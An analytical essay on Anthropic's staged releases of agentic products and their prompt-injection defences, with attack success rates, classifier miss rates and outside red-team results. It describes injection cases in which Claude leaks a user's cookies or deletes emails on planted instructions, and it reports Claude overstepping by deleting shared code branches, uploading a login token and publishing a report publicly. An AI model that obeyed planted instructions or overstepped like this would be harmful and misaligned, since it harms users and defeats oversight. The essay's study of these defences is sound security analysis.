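# Anthropic's staged releases of computer use, Claude Code and Claude for Chrome

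## Computer use as a public beta, October 2024

Anthropic is an AI company whose main product is Claude, a family of language models. Between October 2024 and August 2025, it released three products that let Claude work as an agent, taking actions on a computer to carry out a task instead of only answering in text. Computer use lets Claude operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard; Claude Code edits files and runs commands for programmers; and Claude for Chrome is a browser extension. Anthropic released each one before it considered the product finished. Its release labels, from most to least tentative, are "research preview", "beta" and "general availability". These labels don't determine how many people get access. Computer use began as a beta that any developer could try, and a later "research preview" went to subscribers on two paid plans.

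In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a pop-up, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which reports the company's safety tests, includes an example. A user asked Claude to look at a website and report what it recommended. Claude followed the attacker's instructions on the page, opened a file of the user's private cookies (the small records that keep a person logged in to websites) and pasted the contents into the attacker's page.

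The usual measure of this weakness is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test, the model and the number of attempts. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, attacks on computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. When the attacker could make 200 attempts at each goal, attacks achieved 78.6% of the goals at least once. Safeguards lowered the two figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

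If attempts were independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − 0.178)^10, or 86%, which is higher than the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts. The likely explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. Every 200-attempt rate in the computer-use results is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 goals and that the attacker achieved 11 of them but failed at the other three in all 200 attempts. The single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker.

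### The release

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released computer use to developers along with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Any developer could use it through Anthropic's API, which lets programs send requests to a model, or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and said it was released early to get feedback from developers. Several companies, including Asana, Canva and DoorDash, had already begun trying it on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps.

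Claude controls the computer through the developer's program, which sends it a task and a screenshot. Claude replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. The program performs the action and sends back a new screenshot, and this repeats until Claude replies without requesting another action. The developer supplies the computer, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024). OpenAI, by contrast, hosted the machine for its comparable Code Interpreter feature.

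Claude has to count pixels across the image to click in the right place, which Anthropic's launch research post, *Developing a computer use model*, presents as the critical skill in training. Anthropic trained the model on only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and gave it no internet access during training for safety reasons. Developers could then use the model on the live web, where injected instructions are most likely to appear.

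On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, Claude completed 14.9% of tasks from screenshots alone and 22.0% when it could take more steps. The next-best system scored under 8%, and people generally score 70–75%. Claude had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. Because it saw a series of still images rather than video, it could miss brief notifications. While Anthropic's staff were recording launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one long screen recording and lost the footage. In another, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone.

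Most of the protections described in the launch posts addressed people who might misuse computer use. New classifiers, which are automated checks separate from the model, identified when a customer was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. The US presidential election was two weeks away, so Anthropic also monitored requests for election-related activity and nudged Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

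In prompt injection, by contrast, the user is the victim. Anthropic named the risk but left much of the defence to developers, whom it told to take precautions and begin with low-risk tasks. In a 2025 version of its developer documentation, Anthropic advised them to run Claude in a virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keep login details and other sensitive data away from it, limit it to an approved list of websites, and have a person confirm any action with real consequences. The advice is sensible, but neither launch post gave an attack success rate to help developers decide how strictly to follow it.

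### Anthropic's case for releasing early

Anthropic explained why it was releasing a tool with a known and unsolved security problem. It argued that computer use mainly makes it easier to apply skills a model already has and adds little to the skills themselves, so the chief worry is present-day harm, not future catastrophe. The company checked this against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL). The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with computer use included, needed only ASL-2, the baseline for all Anthropic's models at the time. Later models might need ASL-3 or ASL-4 because they could contribute to catastrophes, and computer use might then increase the risk. Anthropic concluded that it was "likely better to introduce computer use now" and start dealing with the problems while the stakes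 were low than to add the skill for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

The forecast in that argument soon came true. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote that its next model had a substantial probability of needing ASL-3 safeguards. In May, seven months after the beta began, it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards as a precaution, because it had not yet determined whether the model's abilities required them.

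Anthropic's tests for the Opus 4.6 card later gave more direct support to the claim that computer use could aggravate catastrophic risks. Both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse when they worked through a graphical interface, and in some instances they knowingly gave small amounts of help toward developing chemical weapons. This is close to what Anthropic had warned of in 2024. It is also awkward for the conclusion, because computer use had by then been public for more than fifteen months, giving the company time to get ahead of the problem.

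A larger problem with the argument is that present-day harm is its chief concern, but its justification for the release rests on future catastrophes. A model can satisfy the policy in full and still be easy to hijack, because an ASL-2 rating does not measure whether a web page can get Claude to give up a user's cookies. A higher rating would not have helped with that either. When the ASL-3 measures arrived, Anthropic aimed them narrowly at preventing help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

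Anthropic considered only two options, releasing computer use publicly in October 2024 or first releasing it later in a riskier model. A closed trial of the same model would have exposed the problems just as early, and Anthropic chose a similar trial for Claude for Chrome in August 2025.

One reply is that the beta went to developers, who could isolate the machine, and that a model that failed about six in seven OSWorld tasks would not accomplish much on its own. The first point seems right to me, because an isolated machine with no sensitive data on it gives an attacker little to steal.

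The model's clumsiness is a much weaker protection, because copying a cookie into a web page takes only a handful of actions, far fewer than were needed for the tasks the first corporate users were attempting.

OpenAI reportedly judged the same risk differently. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to launch a computer-operating agent, Operator, in January. Concern over prompt injection had delayed the launch, according to a January update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), citing The Information. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate" for doing the same.

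Landymore's account of the same reporting, *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, says some of Zaremba's colleagues were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Anthropic had acknowledged the danger but, in their view, had done little more than advise developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data. One OpenAI employee explained that agents are riskier because they encounter more hostile content as they browse and can do far more damage once an attacker controls them.

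These are a competitor's opinions, partly from unnamed staff and at second hand, and OpenAI had an interest in presenting its delay as caution. The delay was also modest, since both outlets expected Operator within the month, about three months after Claude's computer use beta. Still, Zaremba's complaint concerned the harm that the ASL argument does not address, and a published attack success rate would have helped outsiders judge whether the complaint was fair.

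### The first published attack rates

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, published in February 2025, four months into the beta, gave Anthropic's first figures on injection attacks. Anthropic exposed the model to these attacks in 176 tasks, in settings such as coding, web browsing and email, and graded each task by whether the attacks succeeded. The attack success rate was 26% without safeguards and 12% with safeguards. The safeguards' false positive rate, meaning how often they raised an alarm when there was no attack, was 0.5%.

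As safeguards, Anthropic trained the model to avoid acting on injected instructions and used classifiers to halt it mid-task if they detected an attack. Anthropic reported only the combined effect, not how much each safeguard contributed to the improvement.

Anthropic wrote that its earlier deployment of computer use had informed the evaluations. The misuse evaluation drew on it directly, because testers adapted real examples of harm that Anthropic had observed while monitoring computer use. The link is weaker for prompt injection. Anthropic deliberately filled that test with very challenging attacks, many of which did not yet occur naturally, which suggests that it relied at least as much on anticipating attacks as on experience.

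The 12% may overstate the risk users faced in early 2025, because the test used deliberately hard attacks. But real attackers can adapt to a defence, which a fixed set of attacks cannot do. A year later, in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic described relying on fixed sets as a common pitfall that can create a false sense of security. The figures are also for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not the model developers had been using since October.

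### Stronger attackers

By 2026 Anthropic was testing computer use with Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that keeps refining its attacks against a particular model. The attack success rate depended heavily on the attacker's strength. An earlier version of Shade had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Anthropic and Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in the same mode 28.0% of the time on a single attempt.

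| Model, with extended thinking | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 1 attempt, safeguards | 200 attempts, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 92.9% | 25.2% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |

Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.5 on a single attempt but no better over 200 attempts. With safeguards it did better on both measures, though the proportional improvement was much smaller at 200 attempts. Safeguards also helped less against repeated attempts. For Opus 4.6, they cut the attack success rate by nearly half for a single attempt but by only about a quarter for 200. Anthropic cautioned that the test used simplified scenarios in which the model could always find the injected text, and that rates in real use would probably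 be lower.

In Gray Swan's more general tests of prompt injection, repeated attempts also raised the success rate. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The newest models do considerably better. For Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, the rate after 15 attempts on a general Gray Swan test was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That test was not specific to computer use, so the 2.0% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

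### On users' own desktops

For its first seventeen months, computer use was a tool for developers, who were supposed to run it on an isolated machine. On 23 March 2026, Anthropic brought it to people's own computers as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers, inside Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general work. The Decoder (2026) reported that the preview began on macOS and had reached Windows by 3 April. Claude had also become much better at using computers since 2024. The unsigned blog vibecodehq, a weak source, lists an OSWorld score of 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, about the same as human performance.

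The new setting reversed the first precaution in the developer documentation. Anthropic warns in its help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* that no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications, so other safeguards have to protect them. Claude asks permission before it uses each application. Anthropic blocks some sensitive ones by default, including trading and cryptocurrency platforms, and users can block more. A separate system scans the model's internal activity for signs of prompt injection.

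Anthropic acknowledges a small gap in the permissions. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the window but cannot stop the page from opening.

Anthropic advises users to keep sensitive data out of Claude's reach and to monitor its work. The advice to monitor is in tension with the feature's announcement, *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), which promotes assigning tasks from a phone and letting Claude continue while the user is away. The company gives the familiar reason that it released the feature early to learn where it works and where it falls short.

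The developers' version left beta on 19 August 2026, nearly two years after launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, which announced general availability, lists three improvements, none of which concerns prompt injection: several actions per turn, eligibility for work under US health-privacy law, and a new tool for operating web browsers.

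Claude can now complete a multistep operation in one reply, which creates a new safety risk if developers ask for human confirmation only once per turn. Anthropic's current documentation, *Computer use tool*, tells developers who rely on human confirmation to check before each action instead. It also repeats, almost word for word, the beta-period warning that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

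By November 2026, computer use on users' own desktops had moved from research preview to beta. Individual subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans could use it, but Team and Enterprise customers still had no access.

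## Claude Code, from research preview to automatic approval, 2025 to 2026

TestingCatalog reported that Anthropic launched Claude Code as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025, four months after computer use. The tool works in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Claude could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send its work to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, while keeping the user "in the loop at every step". Anthropic also said that in early testing it had finished in a single pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more.

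Anthropic released Claude Code to learn how developers use Claude for coding, so that it could improve later models. The company had wanted feedback on computer use too, but it had also argued that releasing computer use early was safer. It made no such safety argument for Claude Code. The announcement mentions prompt injection only as a risk of computer use, although a coding agent that reads other people's files and runs commands is exposed to the same kind of attack.

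One likely reason is that Claude Code already had a safeguard, since users had to approve its actions. Anthropic later concluded that this safeguard hardly worked.

The preview lasted less than three months. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced that Claude Code was generally available. The developers' version of computer use took nearly 22 months to reach that stage. Anthropic cited "extensive positive feedback" and connected Claude Code to two popular code editors, but it reported no safety lesson from the preview. In January 2026 it extended access to every standard seat on its Team plan, according to its *Release notes*.

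### Misuse after general availability

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The victims included government bodies, health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The hacker demanded ransoms ranging from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

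Asking the user for approval offers no protection in these cases, because the user is the attacker. The model has to refuse, or Anthropic has to notice the misuse and close the account. A longer preview would not necessarily have revealed either case, since a smaller group of users includes fewer criminals.

### From approving every action to auto mode

Claude Code's release label did not change after May 2025, but Anthropic expanded in stages what the agent could do without asking. At first it asked permission for every file change and command, so users could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). They could avoid the prompts by confining Claude to a sandbox, but a sandbox takes work to set up and interferes with tasks that need the network. They could also turn the checks off with an option called "dangerously skip permissions".

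On 24 March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on the Team plan. In this mode a classifier reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. It allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. When an action is blocked, Claude usually tries another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. A trained detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, also scans what Claude reads and warns it of likely prompt injections.

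Auto mode is meant in large part to stop Claude from going beyond what the user intended while trying to be helpful, even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists incidents of this kind from inside the company. Claude deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database.

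Anthropic published mixed results with the preview. The system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% (nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate for those real actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". It said auto mode was a substantial improvement for someone who had turned all the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed each action carefully. The company said auto mode was meant for users who had turned the checks off, and for work where careful approval was not worth the trouble. It also recommended running auto mode in isolated environments.

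Auto mode then reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). Anthropic (2026) noted in a later digest that it became available in early June through three outside cloud services, where customers had to switch it on themselves. It became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall confirmed that day in *PSA* (2026).

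Enterprise customers and those who pay through the API got the change a little later, so that administrators could review it first. It reached them on 28 September, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider. Users and administrators can still choose another setting. According to Anthropic's current documentation, manual approval remains the default for organisations set up to handle data under US health-privacy law and for unattended runs. In unattended runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

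In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic said the supporting data were specific to Claude Code.

### Do users review what they approve?

In March, auto mode was for people who had stopped checking permission prompts. To make it the default, Anthropic had to show that most people who were nominally still checking them did it poorly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

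An approval rate of 97% is weak evidence by itself that users aren't paying attention, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic pointed out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they do read some things closely. But people can reject a plan because they want the job done differently, rather than because they see a danger in it.

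The figure for bypassed sessions is better evidence of users' habits, but it supports a new default less than it seems to. The default applies to people who have not chosen a setting. People who had chosen to bypass the checks were at most asked once whether they wanted to switch. So the people auto mode most clearly protects had to opt in, while the new default moved people who had been getting prompts, including any who read them, to auto mode.

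The best evidence on those people comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

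The published counts are detailed enough to work out how the two kinds of review overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 6 more than auto mode stopped alone, because the testers caught only about 5% of the 116 commands it missed.

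The testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main reason they approved so many. They did get worse with repetition, blocking about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

A better explanation may be that the testers had little to lose. They were not working on their own projects, and they were presumably keen to finish the task. They knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they did not know the test was about approvals. A developer guarding her own company's database would probably do better, though even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still catch fewer than half as many as auto mode. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode is better than inattentive approval, but it did not compare auto mode with careful reviewers, for whom Anthropic had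 called it a regression.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

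These were real projects with real consequences, which the experiment lacked. But users chose their own setting, and those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or given Claude different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic did not report what share it flagged in each setting. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would have been more common in auto mode overall. There is no particular reason to think it did, but the comparison can't rule this out. A trial that randomly assigned settings to users would resolve both problems.

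Anthropic reported that in one long session inside the company, Claude tried to stop work across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another internal session, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead.

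### Tests by outside firms

Anthropic also paid for tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see whether auto mode's classifier would catch them. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

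Anthropic reported that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure slightly overstates the progress because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to make the improvements. The result on the unseen attacks is stronger evidence, since it shows that the company did more than patch the examples it was given. Neither result estimates how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find failures.

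Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection using 72 scenarios that it built and kept from Anthropic, running each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival coding agent, with a comparable automatic reviewer switched on.

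Finding no successful attacks in 720 attempts is still compatible with attacks working in about 4% of scenarios like these. The attempts covered 72 scenarios, ten times each, and it is safer to calculate from 72 because repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent tests, as the computer use results showed. If attacks would work in a share *p* of such scenarios, the chance of finding none among 72 is (1 − *p*)^72, which falls to about 5% when *p* is about 4%, or three divided by 72. Dividing by 720 instead would give a limit of 0.4%, which is ten times too low.

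Even with permission checks bypassed and no extra safeguards, the latest Claude models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%. If that average covers the three models named above, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. That left auto mode almost nothing to prevent, so the test is much better evidence of the models' own resistance to attacks than of auto mode's effectiveness.

The attacks may have been too easy for these models. Trajectory Labs had tuned them on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker would tune them on the current one. However, 19.03% of them succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with its own checks off, even though nobody had tuned them on that model either.

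### Independent reactions

Willison, who had examined computer use in its first days, responded the day after Anthropic announced the new default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Prompt injection worried him more than accidents. He had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026 and said he would love to be wrong, but he wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. Meanwhile, he preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

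However, Constantin (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, that in independent tests the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got a web page to hijack Claude Code in auto mode in up to 80% of his attempts. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed.

The 80% success rate comes from one attack on a target its author chose, so it doesn't measure everyday risk any better than the zero in 720 does. But it shows that a determined outsider could get past auto mode two weeks after it became the default. Anthropic's documentation still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

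## The Claude for Chrome pilot with 1,000 users, August 2025

On 26 August 2025, three months after making Claude Code generally available, Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, an extension for Google's web browser. It released this agent more cautiously, offering it to only 1,000 people. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* included attack success rates, which the launch posts for computer use had not.

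The extension adds a sidebar where the user types a request. Claude can then look at the page, click buttons, fill in forms and move between sites. Anthropic's staff had used early versions to manage calendars, schedule meetings, draft email replies and handle routine expense reports. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) describes demonstrations in which Claude found property listings on Zillow, summarised comments in Google Docs and added items to a DoorDash cart.

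### Why a logged-in browser is riskier

An agent in a browser where the user is already logged in can use her accounts without knowing any passwords. Anthropic's help page *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome*, from November 2025, describes Claude as working with "your permissions, your logins, and your context". If an attacker gets Claude to press "send" in the user's email account, the email service cannot easily detect that she didn't want the message sent.

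Anthropic had told developers to run computer use on an isolated machine without access to login details, and had warned that prompt injection was more likely to cause harm in applications that require a login. Much of Claude for Chrome's appeal, however, was its access to those applications.

An agent can also undermine the same-origin policy, a basic web protection that stops one open website from reading another's data. If the agent can read one tab and type into another, it can copy data between them. A University of Washington team studied seven popular browsers with AI agents and found that four gave attackers ways around the policy.

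Perplexity, an AI search company, had launched Comet, a browser with an agent, in July. The week before Anthropic's announcement, the security team at Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated this danger in Comet. They found that instructions hidden in a Reddit post could hijack it when a user asked for a summary of the thread. Edwards (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* that the agent could then open the user's Gmail in another tab, extract the email address and trigger a password recovery. Perplexity tried to fix the flaw, but Brave found that the attack still worked.

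Anthropic later said that browsing makes prompt injection more dangerous because any page, advertisement or script might carry an attack, and because a browser agent can take many kinds of action that an attacker could exploit. eWeek quoted Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who argued that companies should use only "task-specific" AI extensions under strict controls. That would leave an attacker with fewer options but also rule out a general assistant like Claude for Chrome.

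### The pilot's rules and safeguards

Anthropic chose its testers from a waitlist of subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). It wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It advised them to start with trusted sites and to avoid sites involving financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information. Anthropic called the testers "trusted users", but it did not explain how it would check that they met these criteria.

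Anthropic described permissions as the first line of defence. Users could grant or withdraw Claude's access to particular websites, and Claude asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. Users could choose an experimental "autonomous mode" that turned off most of these confirmations but kept some protections for highly sensitive actions.

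Anthropic also revised the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request, to tell Claude how to handle sensitive data and requests for sensitive actions. It blocked Claude from some categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. It had also begun to build and test classifiers to detect suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data, even in contexts that seemed legitimate.

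One test attack shows the limits of these protections. Anthropic's testers put an email in a user's inbox that appeared to come from her employer. It asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was needed. While processing the inbox, Claude selected and deleted the user's emails without asking her.

Site permissions would not have prevented this attack, because Claude needed access to the mailbox to do its job. The advice to use trusted sites would not have prevented it either, since a trustworthy email service can still deliver untrustworthy messages. A confirmation prompt might have helped, but Anthropic's examples of high-risk actions did not include deleting email. The remaining defenses were the model itself, the system prompt and the classifiers. With the new safeguards in place, Claude identified the message as a likely phishing attempt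 and did not act on it.

### The attack tests

Anthropic tested the extension with 123 attack cases covering 29 scenarios, all in autonomous mode. The attack success rate was 23.6% without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic did not name the model or say how many attempts the attacker had at each case.

The first rate corresponds to 29 successes in 123 cases (the match with the number of scenarios, also 29, is presumably a coincidence). The second, 11.2%, does not correspond to any whole number of cases, because 13 successes would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%. Anthropic may have run each case several times, or left some cases out of the second test. If it ran all 123 cases equally often, it must have run each one at least four times, since 55 successes in 492 runs is the smallest combination that gives 11.2%.

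Treating the result as roughly 123 independent cases gives a plausible range of about 7% to 18% for the rate with safeguards. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since the cases came from only 29 scenarios. The improvement is still too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

Anthropic also left unclear how much protection Claude had in the first test. In the text, it described 23.6% as the rate without its safeguards, but its chart caption refers to the browser product "with only previous safety mitigations". If the caption is right, the rate for a completely unprotected agent may have been higher.

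The same chart included the older computer use feature. Anthropic gave no figure for it in the text, but wrote that the new safeguards had reduced the browser's rate below that of computer use, which implies a computer use rate between 11.2% and 23.6%. The browser's 11.2% is close to the 12% Anthropic reported in February for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with safeguards, but the tests were different, so the similarity does not show a lack of progress.

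Anthropic separately tested four types of attack specific to browsers. An extension can read parts of a page that a person would never see or would probably overlook, so attackers could hide instructions in invisible form fields, the text of a web address or the title of a tab. The new safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%.

The strength of the zero result depends on the number of attacks tested, which Anthropic did not give. The smallest set that could produce 35.7% is 14 attacks with five successes. Zero successes in 14 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, while zero in 140 would lower that limit to about 2%. Anthropic had also designed some of the safeguards specifically for browser attacks, so the result is weak evidence about attacks the company had not anticipated.

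Neither test measured the default setting, in which users confirm risky actions. Confirmation should lower the attack success rate, but only if users pay attention. In Anthropic's later experiment with Claude Code, testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If users of the extension blocked the same share of attacks, and every successful attack triggered a prompt, confirmation would lower the success rate from 11.2% to 9.7%. The pilot's testers may well have been more careful because they were working in their own accounts.

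In November, Anthropic retested the pilot's safeguards against an attacker that could adapt. The safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate by less than a quarter for every model tested.

### Anthropic's case for a pilot

Anthropic considered browser agents inevitable because so much work happens in browsers, and argued that this made safety work urgent. OpenAI had offered its Operator agent to everyone on its $200-a-month plan since January, and Microsoft had added similar abilities to its Copilot Studio business product in April, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome in limited beta*. Anthropic had been ahead of OpenAI when it released computer use, but was now behind in offering a browser agent.

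Even if browser agents are inevitable, they don't have to work in the user's own browser. Edwards noted that OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Agent used a separate, sandboxed one. Competition is a better argument for researching defences than for releasing another vulnerable product, and Anthropic did say it would share what it learned with developers building browser agents on its API.

Anthropic also argued that internal testing cannot reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. This argument is convincing for ordinary use, because a thousand people could soon show what they want from a browser agent and where the permission controls get in their way. Anthropic planned to use what it learned to develop better controls.

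A small pilot is much less suited to discovering real attacks. Many of the attacks in Anthropic's February tests did not yet occur outside testing. The pilot's rules also protected testers by steering them away from unfamiliar sites, where they would have been more likely to encounter an attack, and this limited what Anthropic could learn. Even if none of the 1,000 testers encountered an attack, up to about 0.3% of similar users might still encounter one over the same period, which would be up to about 3,000 people in a product with a million users.

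Anthropic planned to use the attacks it found to train its models, and to make sure classifiers caught what the models missed. This could work even if attacks were rare, because a single example can reveal a type of attack that nobody had tested. But it depends on Anthropic noticing the attack, and a successful prompt injection may look like a normal request from the user.

Anthropic planned to expand access gradually as safeguards improved. It wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available, but it set no threshold. A target such as 1% would have meant little without a specified test, since an easier set of attacks would lower the rate without making anyone safer. Anthropic could have specified both the target and the test. Because it specified neither, outsiders could not tell whether a later expansion met the standard the company had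 in mind in August.

### Willison's objection

On the day of the announcement, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. He had recently predicted that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension would prove "fatally flawed", and he struggled to see how releasing one without completely reliable protection could be a good idea. But he credited Anthropic for devoting most of its post to security, and called its approach the most "open-eyed" he had seen.

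The 11.2% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of tasks that went wrong. It could still be called catastrophic because attacks are easy to repeat. If an attacker sent one malicious email to each of the 1,000 testers, and all of them let Claude read it in autonomous mode, about 112 attacks would succeed at the rate in Anthropic's test. With a million users, about 112,000 would succeed. Anthropic compared prompt injection to phishing, but a phishing email has to fool each person separately, while wording that works against one user's Claude is likely to work against many others.

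The same calculation supports keeping the pilot small. Restricting access to 1,000 people limited the number of possible victims, and blocking financial sites made some of the most profitable attacks harder. Confirmation was on by default, and Anthropic had asked people with sensitive setups not to take part. Anthropic also agreed with Willison that the extension was not ready for general release. His complaint about the failure rate is therefore a stronger argument against a wide release than against the pilot.

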